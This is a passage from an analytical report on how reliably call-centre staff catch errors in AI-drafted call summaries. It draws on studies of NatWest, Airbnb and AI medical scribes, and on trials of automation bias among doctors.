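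The score would probably still overstate how well people review at work. Someone taking a test expects to find errors and has the transcript in front of them, with no caller waiting. Seeded errors, which are mistakes a manager deliberately puts into live drafts, come closer to normal conditions. A test based on a transcript also can't cover transcription errors such as Ms Reid's £50, so a trainer would have to play the recording to test for those.

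### Trained doctors still followed faulty advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of AI-literacy training. The course covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use ordinary medical references and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

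The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged. The other 22 received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who didn't know which group each participant was in then scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the next diagnostic steps.

| Outcome across all six cases | Unchanged advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
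|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These are averages over all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap in reasoning scores on the faulty cases was about 28 points. The doctors could choose whether to look at the advice, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the faulty advice may have been larger.

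The result suggests that a short module is unlikely to solve the problem, because these were qualified doctors with far more AI training than a call centre is likely to provide. ACC expects to save 30 seconds a call in its contact centre. At that rate, an employee would have to take 120 calls to make up for one hour of training and 2,400 calls to make up for 20 hours. At 50 calls a day, 2,400 calls would take nearly ten working weeks.

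But the trial cannot show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained comparison group. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points, which would mean the course did nothing to protect people from faulty advice, or they might have lost 25, which would mean it prevented a good deal of harm. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to take the course or not, then give some in each group faulty advice.

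Part of the gap may also come from something other than automation bias. On the three altered cases, one group received ChatGPT's original recommendation and the other received a wrong one. A doctor who spotted the error and rejected the advice still had to solve the case without help, and so could score lower than a doctor who received good advice. A third group with no AI advice would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled.

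The percentages are also hard to apply to call centres because diagnosis differs from reviewing a call. The doctors had to work out an answer that nobody had told them, whereas Ms Reid's reviewer heard the facts from her and should find some errors easier to recognise. But the reviewer starts from the software's text, while the doctors could ignore ChatGPT and start from the case.

An earlier trial in Pakistan, reported in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, also can't isolate the effect of AI training. It covered 60 doctors between December 2024 and May 2025, all of whom received the training before the researchers assigned them to groups.

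A third trial suggests that trained people can still improve. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases again contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a red, amber or green signal. Three different language models supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

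The interval is wide, so the true benefit could be small. All the doctors had training and both groups received faulty advice, so the improvement came from what they saw while working on the cases. That is a reason to doubt that a course beforehand is enough. It doesn't show that the course was useless, because doctors without training might have ignored the signals or relied on them too much.

### Do warnings, videos and practice work better?

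A call centre is more likely to give staff a few minutes of instruction than 20 hours. There is good evidence that even a brief warning can change how people respond to AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a language model instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that such models can be told to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their beliefs by 48.1% (95% confidence interval: 36.8% to 59.5%), but did not significantly reduce their trust in generative AI more broadly.

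That is a large effect for a simple warning, and the samples were far bigger than in the medical trials. But the experiments measured resistance to persuasion, and people can resist persuasion by being more sceptical of everything the model tells them. A reviewer has to work out which particular statements are wrong. If a warning made Ms Reid's reviewer distrust the whole draft equally, it wouldn't show them that £50 needed changing or help them remember her lost job. It might make them read the draft more slowly, which could help, but the experiments didn't test that.

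Longer exercises can also raise people's AI-literacy scores. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants did a role-play called LLMimic, in which they went through training as if they were a language model. These 141 people reported an average AI literacy of 55.22, against 51.44 for 133 people in a comparison group. The difference, a little more than half a standard deviation, is not trivial. The gains included understanding AI, applying it and choosing a tool to program it, none of which requires finding a mistake in a text. A call centre that judged its training module by a similar questionnaire could find that scores rose while staff missed just as many errors.

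Some trials measure how people perform on a task but give every participant some training. Koyuturk et al. (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user. Participants worked with GPT-4o on rankings for survival scenarios, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' rankings before and after training. Everyone watched a short video on general AI literacy and sycophancy. The experimental group also watched a second video, with advice on noticing when the model was merely agreeing with them and five prompting strategies. Because both groups watched the first video, comparing them tests only what the second video added, not the effect of AI-literacy videos in general. The prompting strategies would also be little use to an employee reviewing a draft they didn't ask for.

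Practice seems more promising than another explanation, because reviewing is a skill. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then used a web application with a built-in chatbot. A call-centre version could have staff correct faulty summaries and then show them what they had missed. An employee who has just left the wrong date, 14 May, in Mr Hale's note will probably learn more from seeing that mistake than from another reminder to check dates. No trial yet shows that this kind of practice raises the share of errors staff catch in call summaries.

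ACC is large enough to test its own module without leaving anyone untrained. It could randomly assign half of its roughly 300 contact-centre users to correct a set of drafts just before the module, and the other half to correct the same set just after it. With ten faulty drafts per person, mixed in with sound ones, the test should be large enough to detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 50%. If the second group did no better, ACC would know to change the module before relying on it. Testing staff again three months later would show whether any benefit had faded and help ACC decide how often to repeat the training.

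## How often are the drafts wrong, and how often do staff correct them?

Companies that use AI-written summaries have published some figures on how accurate the drafts are and how often staff edit them. None appears to have published a catch rate, the share of faults that staff correct before saving. Calculating one requires data on both accuracy and edits for the same drafts. The most useful estimate of faults comes from Airbnb, where an expert's labels imply that between 6 and 13 of every 100 AI-written notes had a fault that mattered.

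### A bank whose advisers left 89% of drafts alone

NatWest Group, a British bank, built a system called AutoSumm to summarize conversations between its advisers and customers. *AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system handles about 12,000 conversations a month for more than 300 advisers in one part of the business. Advisers review each summary before it goes into the customer record.

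Unlike staff who answer calls about broadband bills, these advisers discuss investments, borrowing and family plans. The sample summary mentions a property purchase of about £2.5 million. Drafts can take up to an hour to arrive, so an adviser may have spoken to someone else by then. AutoSumm saves an average of 15 minutes per call, compared with the 30 seconds ACC hoped for, which should leave advisers more time for checking.

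NatWest's figures come from different places and count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| 94% factual consistency | The paper doesn't say | The paper doesn't say |
| 89% no edits | Summaries that advisers left unchanged | More than 300 summaries over two weeks |
| 1% major corrections | Summaries in which advisers rewrote sentences containing key information | The same summaries |
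| 85% "Strongly Agree" | Summaries that advisers rated highly for accuracy, completeness and clarity | More than 150 summaries, rated by 22 advisers |

The 89% is the share of summaries that advisers left unedited, according to a log of what they did. The abstract says these summaries "required no edits", but the log can't show whether they needed any.

At 12,000 conversations a month, AutoSumm would produce about 5,500 summaries in two weeks. The analysis covers about 300, or one in eighteen, and Gupta and colleagues don't explain how they chose those 300. About three of them (1%) had major corrections, so even if the sample was random, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 3%.

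Advisers made minor changes, such as fixing grammar or adding context, to 8.5% of the summaries and changed fewer than five words in another 1.5%. These categories measure how much advisers changed rather than how serious the error was. Correcting Ms Reid's £50 to £15, or the date of Mr Hale's engineer visit from 14 May to 16 May, would change one item in one sentence, so NatWest would presumably not count either as a major correction, however serious the error.

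The advisers' ratings have a similar weakness. An adviser who has forgotten that a customer mentioned a debt will agree that a summary that omits the debt is complete. The ratings would be stronger evidence if the advisers had replayed the calls first, but the paper doesn't mention that they did.

The 94% is the only one of these figures that is supposed to measure accuracy directly, but the abstract gives it without a unit. If it counts summaries, 6 in 100 contain something false. If it counts statements, far more summaries do, because each contains several statements. The sample summary has nine bullet points. If each had a 94% chance of being right, independently of the others, all nine would be right in about 57% of such summaries (0.94⁹), and the other 43% would contain at least one false statement.

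The paper's only other count of faults comes from 76 items that people labelled to test an automatic checker. Six or seven of them contained an unsupported or wrong statement, depending on how one reads the results table. Nobody can estimate the rate for ordinary summaries from this count without knowing how NatWest picked the items.

During a pilot with 10 advisers, NatWest found that short conversations produced worse summaries with more false statements, and it stopped summarising calls that lasted under three minutes or had fewer than 50 words of transcript. *FECT* (2025), a paper on checking AI-written claims about contact-centre conversations, gives an example of how this can happen. Someone asked a language model what the customer had called about, but the recording held only a voicemail. The model answered "the management system". A call centre that handles many brief calls could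 have more fabrications than NatWest found, unless it filters those calls out too.

The figures may also be out of date. NatWest first ran AutoSumm on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023, and newer models may well make fewer mistakes. But call centres don't always use newer models, and ACC's assessment named a model from 2022.

### Why an edit rate cannot give a catch rate

NatWest's two main figures, that 6% of drafts are faulty and that advisers edit 11%, don't show which drafts the advisers edited. Advisers could therefore edit nearly twice as many drafts as are faulty and still leave some of the faulty ones uncorrected.

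Suppose there are 1,000 drafts, of which 60 are faulty and 110 get edited. The results could be any of these:

| Which drafts reviewers edit | Faulty drafts corrected | Catch rate | Saved summaries still faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 faulty ones, which they fix, and 50 sound ones | 60 | 100% | 0% |
| A random 110, fixing every fault they come across | About 7 | About 11% | About 5.3% |
| Only sound ones | 0 | 0% | 6% |

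The manager sees an edit rate of 11% in each case. Even a manager who knew that reviewers had edited all 60 faulty drafts couldn't tell whether they had corrected them, because an edited draft can still be faulty, as Ms Reid's was.

The example assumes that both percentages count summaries and describe the same set of drafts, but Gupta and colleagues don't establish either point. If the 94% came from a test before launch and the 11% from live use, the share of faulty drafts in live use could be higher or lower than 6%, which would make the example's starting figure wrong.

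An edit rate does set one limit. Reviewers can't correct a draft without changing it, so:

Catch rate ≤ number of edited drafts ÷ number of faulty drafts

If 60 drafts were faulty, reviewers who edited 110 drafts could have corrected any number of the faulty ones, from none to all. The number of edits limits the share they could have corrected only when faulty drafts outnumber edits. If the 94% figure counted statements rather than drafts, and 430 of the 1,000 drafts were faulty, the reviewers could have corrected at most 26% of the faulty ones.

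The sizes of the edits might narrow the range further. Suppose the advisers' minor edits, which were to grammar and context, never corrected a false statement. Then only the larger edits could have, and advisers made those to 2.5% of summaries, or 25 in 1,000. If 60 of those 1,000 drafts were faulty, advisers caught at most 25 of the 60, or 42%. This is a weak reason to doubt that NatWest's advisers caught nearly everything, because it adds a third assumption to two that are already shaky.

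A company that uses edits to measure quality can also misread a change in the edit rate. NatWest began tracking edits because advisers couldn't consistently give feedback on each summary, and the edits became part of how it monitors the system. A lower edit rate may mean that the drafts have improved, but it could equally mean that advisers are too busy to read them, as they might be in December. In that case, AutoSumm would appear to be improving while more errors reached customer records.

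Some software makes even the edit rate hard to recover. According to NiCE's *Automated Summary (AutoSummary) Setup*, an edited version exists only if the employee changed the summary and saved it. Otherwise, a request for the edited version returns the AI's text. NiCE advises customers to collect summaries on the same day, because the system keeps them for a limited time that depends on the channel and settings. A manager who looks for the edits months later may find only the final notes.

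### What an expert found in Airbnb's notes

Airbnb has come closer to measuring how well people find faults. Wu and colleagues had an expert auditor label the faults in AI-written notes for 522 customer-support cases. They then compared the auditor's labels with the majority verdict from three passes by human annotators. They also compared them with the verdicts of GPT-4o, OpenAI's language model, which answered the same yes-or-no questions as the annotators.

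The evaluators judged whether each note covered the customer's issue, included what the employee had promised to do, and was true to the conversation. The first two criteria test for omissions, and the third tests for fabrications and distortions.

| Question | Evaluator | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue covered | Annotators | 95.9% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 64.2% | 17 of 27 |
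| | GPT-4o | 97.4% | 94.1% | 59.3% | 72.7% | 16 of 27 |
| Employee's promise captured | Annotators | 96.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4 of 12 |
| | GPT-4o | 96.5% | 38.9% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 7 of 12 |
| True to the conversation | Annotators | 92.9% | 33.3% | 45.6% | 38.5% | 10 of 22 |
| | GPT-4o | 93.5% | 41.0% | 72.7% | 52.5% | 16 of 22 |

Accuracy is the share of the evaluator's verdicts that matched the auditor's. Recall is the share of the faults found by the auditor that the evaluator also found, and precision is the share of the evaluator's flagged faults that the auditor agreed with. F1 combines precision and recall in one score. Recall is the closest of these to a catch rate, although a reviewer, unlike the evaluator, also has to correct the fault.

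The last column isn't in the paper. Wu and colleagues don't define which verdict counts as a positive result, but positives must have been rare, because the evaluators agreed with the auditor more than 90% of the time while missing many of them. This suggests that a positive result means a fault rather than a sound note. The counts in the table are the whole numbers that reproduce the published scores almost exactly, with about 450 to 460 usable cases for each question.

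The auditor found that about 6% of notes missed the customer's issue, 3% missed a promise and 5% contained something untrue. The share of notes with at least one of these faults was therefore between about 6%, if the faults overlapped as much as possible, and about 13%, if no note had more than one kind. This range applies to ordinary cases only if the 522 cases Airbnb chose were representative.

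The annotators found 31 of the 61 faults across the three questions. On truthfulness they found 10 of 22 and raised 20 false alarms. Their accuracy scores were still high because most notes were fine. Approving every note unread would have matched the auditor on truthfulness about 95% of the time, more often than either the annotators or GPT-4o did. A call centre that judged reviewers by their share of correct verdicts would therefore favour those who approved notes without reading them.

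GPT-4o did better than the annotators on most of the scores and worked about 15 times faster. The samples of faults are too small to determine how large its advantage is. For the annotators' 10 out of 22, the 95% confidence interval is about 27% to 65%. The labels also depend on a single expert, who could have missed some faults.

The annotators had several advantages over an employee who has just finished a call. They had the full conversation in front of them, a list of specific questions, including whether the note had the dates and amounts right, and no customer waiting on the line. These advantages suggest that an employee with a few seconds of after-call work would catch fewer faults. But the annotators had to learn everything from the text, while an employee who remembers making a promise to the customer may notice at once that the draft lacks it. It isn't clear which difference matters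 more, so the figure for employees could be above or below half. The study does at least show that people can miss many faults even with the conversation open and time to read it.

### Which notes were better, the AI's or the employees'?

A draft can contain errors and still be better than the note an employee would have written. Airbnb had annotators compare notes from its earlier AI system with notes that employees wrote themselves.

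| Language | Completeness: AI | Completeness: employees | Truthfulness: AI | Truthfulness: employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.4% | 68.3% | 91.7% | 80.1% |
| French | 89.4% | 60.4% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Spanish | 83.5% | 58.5% | 90.4% | 77.5% |

The AI notes scored higher throughout, and the gap in completeness is large. This is evidence against the idea that AI has replaced accurate staff-written notes with careless automatic ones. The truthfulness scores should be read with more caution, because the annotators compared the notes with the conversation. Employees also record things they did outside it, like the search for a missing payment in the note that NiCE printed. An annotator could mark such an entry as untrue because nobody mentioned it in the conversation.

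The measured error rate also depends on who does the checking. GPT-4o gave Airbnb's earlier model a truthfulness score of 99.5% on 1,200 cases, while the human annotators gave the English notes 91.7%. These scores imply fault rates of 0.5% and 8.3%, so the rate from human checking is about 17 times as high.

Part of the gap may come from different samples and questions. The annotators also raise false alarms, while GPT-4o misses some faults and had more lenient instructions. It had to ignore wrong names, dates and numbers when judging whether a note described the customer's issue correctly. A separate question covered dates and payments but excluded wrong check-in dates. Airbnb may have good reasons to exclude them, since its booking system already holds those dates. At a broadband company with no separate booking record, a wrong appointment date would be among the worst errors in the note.

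Accuracy also varied between languages. In later tests, French notes contained more wrong numbers, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the way French forms them. The word for 84, for example, means "four twenties and four". Spanish notes more often left out what the employee had done to solve the problem, which they attribute to verb forms such as *enviaré* ("I will send") and *enviaría* ("I would send"). A call centre that tests only English drafts could therefore underestimate the errors in its other languages.

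### What Airbnb learned from employees' edits

Airbnb uses employees' edits to train its model, so it had to check the quality of those edits. Wu and colleagues report that some edits reflected personal preference or the needs of one case. If an edited line failed the quality check, a more powerful language model rewrote it. Airbnb then compared the versions before and after the edit and kept only the pairs with a clear improvement.

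This process gave Airbnb 8,000 training examples, but the paper doesn't report how many edits Airbnb started with. If it kept 8,000 out of 9,000, employees' edits are nearly always improvements. If it kept 8,000 out of 80,000, most edits do little for accuracy, and the edit rate is an even weaker measure of how often drafts are wrong.

Training on the selected edits raised the model's completeness score from 82.4% to 84.2%, but its truthfulness score only from 99.5% to 99.6%. This may be because employees mostly added missing facts, or because GPT-4o, which did the scoring, had already rated truthfulness so highly that the score could hardly rise.

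The formula for the residual error rate assumes that reviewers add no new errors to correct drafts. The need to filter edits also weakens this assumption. An employee who misremembers a call can replace a correct amount with a wrong one. At Airbnb, that mistake would stay in the notes as the conversation continues, because the software feeds the edited lines back to the model and requests only new ones. Any error in the draft that the employee doesn't correct stays for the same reason.

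### Summaries that mislead without a false statement

A summary can pass a sentence-by-sentence fact check and still leave out what the next employee needs. Here is another invented draft of Ms Reid's call:

> Ms Reid said her October bill was £15 higher than usual. Her son had ordered a sports channel by mistake. The employee said it was now off her account. Ms Reid asked for the extra charge back.

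Nothing in the draft is false, but it omits her lost job, the employee's promise to note it and the callback by Friday. A checker that compared each sentence with the transcript would find no errors, and a reviewer who did the same would save the draft.

In *Spot the BlindSpots*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2025) looked for this kind of problem by having 20 language models summarise 2,500 real contact-centre transcripts. They checked the summaries for 15 kinds of imbalance, such as giving too much space to one speaker or softening a customer's anger. All three work for Observe.AI, which sells software to contact centres.

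The BlindSpot method uses a language model to label each turn of the conversation, for instance as "negative" in sentiment. It then splits the summary into single claims and labels those the same way. Coverage is the share of the conversation's labels that also appear in the summary. If a call contains five kinds of specific detail and the summary includes two, coverage is 40%.

| What the summary could preserve | Average coverage across 20 models |
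|---|---|
| Who spoke | 98.1% |
| Urgency | 92.5% |
| Solutions | 84.7% |
| Sentiment | 82.6% |
| Topics | 77.5% |
| The employee's actions | 67.5% |
| Repeated information | 61.6% |
| Kinds of specific detail, such as case or callback numbers | 53.7% |

Coverage of specific details ranged from 44.7% for the weakest model to 71.0% for the best. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues conclude that summaries typically omit nearly half of all named details. But their measure counts kinds of detail, so a summary that mentioned only one of three payments would still get full credit for amounts of money. The share of individual details lost could therefore be higher.

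But a low score doesn't mean a high error rate. The summaries were on average about a twenty-fourth of the length of the transcripts, so they had to omit most of what people said. Some of that, such as a customer spelling out her postcode for a security check, doesn't need to be recorded. BlindSpot doesn't separate details that belong in the record from those that don't, and it didn't test whether the omissions harmed anyone. Its results do show where a reviewer should look for missing facts.

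The second measure, the fidelity gap, measures changes in emphasis. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between each label's share of the conversation and its share of the summary. Suppose 60% of the turns in a call are neutral, 20% negative and 20% positive, while half the summary's claims are neutral and half negative. The gap is (10 + 30 + 20) ÷ 2, or 30 percentage points. Every claim might be true, but a reader would think the call had gone worse than it did.

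Across the models, summaries gave too much weight to negative sentiment and the early part of the call, and too little to instructions and attempts to build rapport. A supervisor who judged employees from summaries alone might think they were less friendly than they really were. Customers also often call back about an instruction, for example when they were told to restart a router and it didn't help.

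The order of events had by far the largest gap, at 72.9 points. Some of this probably comes from the format, since many summaries put the problem first and the resolution last regardless of the order of the conversation. Reordering does harm when it alters cause and effect. If a customer became angry because the employee refused a refund, a summary that mentions the anger first makes it look as if the customer was already angry before the refusal.

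Ordinary quality scores didn't reliably reflect this. A language model judging the summaries gave them an average of 4.64 out of 5. Amazon's Nova Pro, one of the highest-scoring models, got 4.85 but still had a gap of 74.9 points for the order of events. When the researchers told nine models to correct the imbalances, average coverage rose by 3.6 points but the quality score fell by 0.28. A company that chose its software by such a score could therefore choose the version that leaves more out.

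GPT-4o supplied most of the labels for BlindSpot and matched human labels 93.7% of the time in a check. Some of the measured differences will therefore be labelling mistakes, but these are unlikely to explain a difference as large as the loss of specific details. All the transcripts were in English. The study covered only the drafts, so it provides no evidence on how many of the missing facts employees would have restored.

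### Staff who said most of the text needed work

Employees at a power company's call centre in southern China described a very different experience from the one NatWest's edit log suggests. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the text the AI filled in for staff needed correction or deletion.

The researchers spent a week at one regional centre of Guangxi Power Grid, watched how staff worked and interviewed 13 of them. All 13 answered calls from the public, and two were also team leaders. Nine had a year's experience or less. The lead author works for the company, so researchers from outside the customer-service team collected and analysed the interviews. The researchers didn't use the system's logs and no one counted the corrections, so "most" is based on what staff said.

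It also covers more than errors. The AI transcribes the call and fills in a form with the customer's details and the reason for calling. Staff complained that its descriptions were wordy and didn't use the company's standard terms. One team leader with ten years' experience said he could often describe a problem in a sentence or two, and that trimming the AI's text might take longer than typing his own.

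Other complaints concerned accuracy. The software split phone numbers into pieces, so an employee had to type them by hand. It mixed up words that sound alike and transcribed strong accents and Cantonese poorly. One employee said that on calls of more than 30 minutes it might transcribe only the first 10 or 15. A summary based on such a transcript would lack whatever the customer said later, and an employee who scrolled up to check it would not find the missing part in the transcript either.

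The team leader warned that if staff simply accepted the system's suggestions, "there will be many errors". He was referring to the form, in which the software uses the address to choose the local unit that supplies the power. A wrong address can send the job to the wrong team, and the company would find out within hours, which may help to explain why staff corrected so much. By contrast, a wrong remark about a customer's family in a bank's records might do no visible harm for years.

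All the quoted remarks about editing the AI's text come from this one team leader. Others may have agreed with him in interviews that the paper doesn't quote, but it is unclear how many did. Several employees also liked the transcription. One said she couldn't do without it for addresses, and that it had once let her finish a call when her headset stopped working.

The Guangxi and NatWest findings are compatible. NatWest held a workshop with advisers to decide what a summary should contain, while the Guangxi software gave staff a generic template that didn't match their forms. That difference alone could explain why NatWest's advisers changed so little. They might also have overlooked more errors than Guangxi's staff did. Guangxi's staff could have corrected nearly every error, or spent their effort on wording and missed some of the wrong addresses. Neither study compared the saved text with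 the call.

### Has anyone checked saved summaries against recordings?

No published field study or audit appears to have compared summaries reviewed by call-centre staff with the recordings. Airbnb's expert examined AI-written notes but didn't measure what employees had corrected. NatWest counted corrections without publishing how many faults remained.

Some companies may have done such checks privately. Verint's *What Makes an AI Call Summary Worth Trusting?* describes quality-assurance teams working with the supplier's consultants on the accuracy of summaries. Their work could produce an error rate for summaries after staff review if it included those that employees had already approved, not just unreviewed drafts.

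NatWest already has most of what it would need to check how often its advisers leave errors in the summaries. It saves the transcript and summary together in the customer record, and it logs the original draft and its edits. Advisers left about 267 of the roughly 300 summaries in the two-week sample unchanged. Comparing those 267 with the recordings would reveal any errors the advisers had left uncorrected.

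## How many errors do reviewers catch in similar work?

Medical researchers have come closer than call centres to measuring how many errors reviewers catch. In a recent simulation, doctors corrected about a third of the faulty AI drafts they reviewed. In an older study of dictated notes, doctors removed about half of the serious errors still present when the notes reached them. Both jobs differ from checking a call summary, and some of the differences favour the call-centre employee.

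### Doctors replying to patients' messages

Some American health systems now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through online portals. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in *npj Digital Medicine* that tested whether doctors notice when a draft is wrong. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes.

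| Fault in the drafted reply | What a doctor needed to notice it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medication | Careful reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current advice |
| No mention that the symptoms could mean a blood clot | The patient's message and medical knowledge |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug | The message and medical knowledge |

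On average, each of the 20 doctors caught about 33% of the faulty drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about the child.

Only one doctor corrected all four drafts, which is less surprising than it sounds because even a doctor who catches 80% of faulty drafts has only a 41% chance of catching four out of four (0.8⁴). The average catch rate is a better measure of how well the group reviewed, but a rough one. Treating the 80 decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 45%, and the real uncertainty is larger because there were only four errors.

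Between 35% and 45% of the doctors (seven to nine people) sent each faulty draft without changing a word. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited each draft and left the error in. Edit-tracking software would have shown more than half of the doctors changing each faulty draft, although only about a third fixed the error.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. A call centre that surveyed its staff about its AI-written summaries could get equally reassuring answers even if staff were missing most of the errors.

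Three of the four errors required medical knowledge to spot, which makes the task harder than most call-centre reviews. Ms Reid's reviewer doesn't need such knowledge to tell that she said £15. But the doctors could compare the reply with the patient's message, while the employee has to rely on memory or open a transcript. The doctors may also have had longer for each draft, since neither account of the simulation mentions a time limit.

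The medication typo is the closest match to a call-centre error, because doctors could find it without making a diagnosis. At least 13 doctors still left it in. Some may have seen it and thought it harmless, but a call-centre employee could make the same judgement about a misspelt street name and send an engineer to the wrong address.

### Does experience help?

An experiment with radiologists suggests that experienced reviewers are better at resisting a wrong suggestion. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on the standard scale for breast X-rays. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

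| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right, so a manager who looked only at those cases would have had no reason to think one group needed more support than another.

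The percentages themselves probably don't apply to call centres. A mammogram can be hard to read, and some radiologists would have chosen the wrong category even without a suggestion, whereas an employee who has just booked an engineer for 16 May knows the date.

Experienced reviewers' advantage is more likely to carry over to call summaries, because someone who knows that only the billing team can approve refunds will doubt a draft that says a phone agent agreed to one.

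### What doctors have to find in AI-written visit notes

AI scribes are the closest medical equivalent to call-summary software. They transcribe a consultation and draft a note, which the doctor checks and signs. Like the call-centre employee, the doctor took part in the conversation.

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes produced from 142 consultations. Some consultations were recorded encounters and others were scenarios written for research, and none involved a real patient. AI models searched the notes for errors, and the researchers counted an error only if a panel of models told to refute it failed to do so. By that standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. A clinician who had no other part in the study checked 12 of the errors and agreed with all of them.

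Someone who took part in the conversation should easily catch some of these errors. Two of the three scribes wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one consultation, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note described the rash under an examination heading. A call summary could similarly report that an employee had run a line test when they had only talked about running one.

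In another consultation error, the doctor mentioned a treatment and then explicitly took it back, but two of the scribes recorded it as care the patient had received. The wrong date in Mr Hale's draft was a similar error, because it also appeared in the transcript.

Fox and colleagues also measured how much their error count depended on the standard for counting. They gave the same model the same possible errors twice, and it confirmed 9.3% of them under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in that sample had at least one error.

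The catch rate also depends on what counts as an error, because it is the number of corrected drafts divided by the number of faulty ones. Suppose reviewers correct 20 of 100 drafts well enough to satisfy either a lenient or a strict standard. The catch rate is 71% if the lenient standard finds 28 faulty drafts, but 21% if the strict one finds 97. The doctors' 33% catch rate in the simulation was for errors that the researchers considered significant. A call centre that counted every clumsy phrase would probably get a lower rate from equally careful staff.

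Fox and colleagues describe a software supplier's preprint by Bergman and colleagues that covers 385 consultations. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI-written notes, while clinicians working without its help found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the faulty notes, or the software may have flagged many notes that were fine. Both probably happened to some extent.

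### What doctors notice in drafts of their own visits

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in 2024. In the pilot, 31 volunteer doctors checked AI-drafted notes on their own conversations with patients. They answered a short questionnaire about 356 drafts, usually on the day of the visit, with separate questions about omissions, invented statements, bias, and real information that the software had included by accident or attributed to the wrong person.

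| What the doctors reported | Share of the 356 drafts |
|---|---|
| An omission | 18.0% |
| A fabrication | 11.5% |
| Information included by accident or misattributed | 9.3% |
| Bias | 1.1% |
| Any error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it | 5.3% |

About a third of the drafts had at least one problem. In one, the software recorded a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. A call summary might similarly confuse an account holder with a relative who calls on their behalf.

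This is encouraging for call centres because it shows that people who took part in a conversation can recognise every kind of fault in a draft of it. But the doctors had a questionnaire listing what to look for, and call-centre staff usually don't. The results also don't include any errors the doctors overlooked.

The researchers also obtained the software supplier's editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors left 14.9% of the notes unedited, compared with 89% at NatWest, but these figures can't show which group checked more carefully.

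The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. If call-centre staff differ as much, an average catch rate of 40% could mean that everyone catches about 40% of errors, or that a few people catch nearly all of them and the rest catch very few, and those two teams would need different remedies.

Clinicians' edits seem to deal mostly with facts. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation* classified the changes that clinicians made to AI drafts from 200 visits. The clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%) and prescriptions (27.3%). Changes of style were much rarer (7.2%).

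Research on AI scribes has mostly examined the drafts. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, argue that researchers should instead follow errors after the doctor signs, because other people and software copy and summarise signed notes. A small mistake can then spread through a patient's record. The same could happen to Ms Reid if the next employee's software drew on her faulty summary.

### Signed notes compared with the recording

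*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) examined 217 notes that 144 American doctors had dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software turned each dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed the note. The study used older technology, with no language model summarising the dictation. The researchers kept every version of each note and compared it with a careful transcription of the audio. A call centre would need to do the same to measure how many errors its own reviewers catch.

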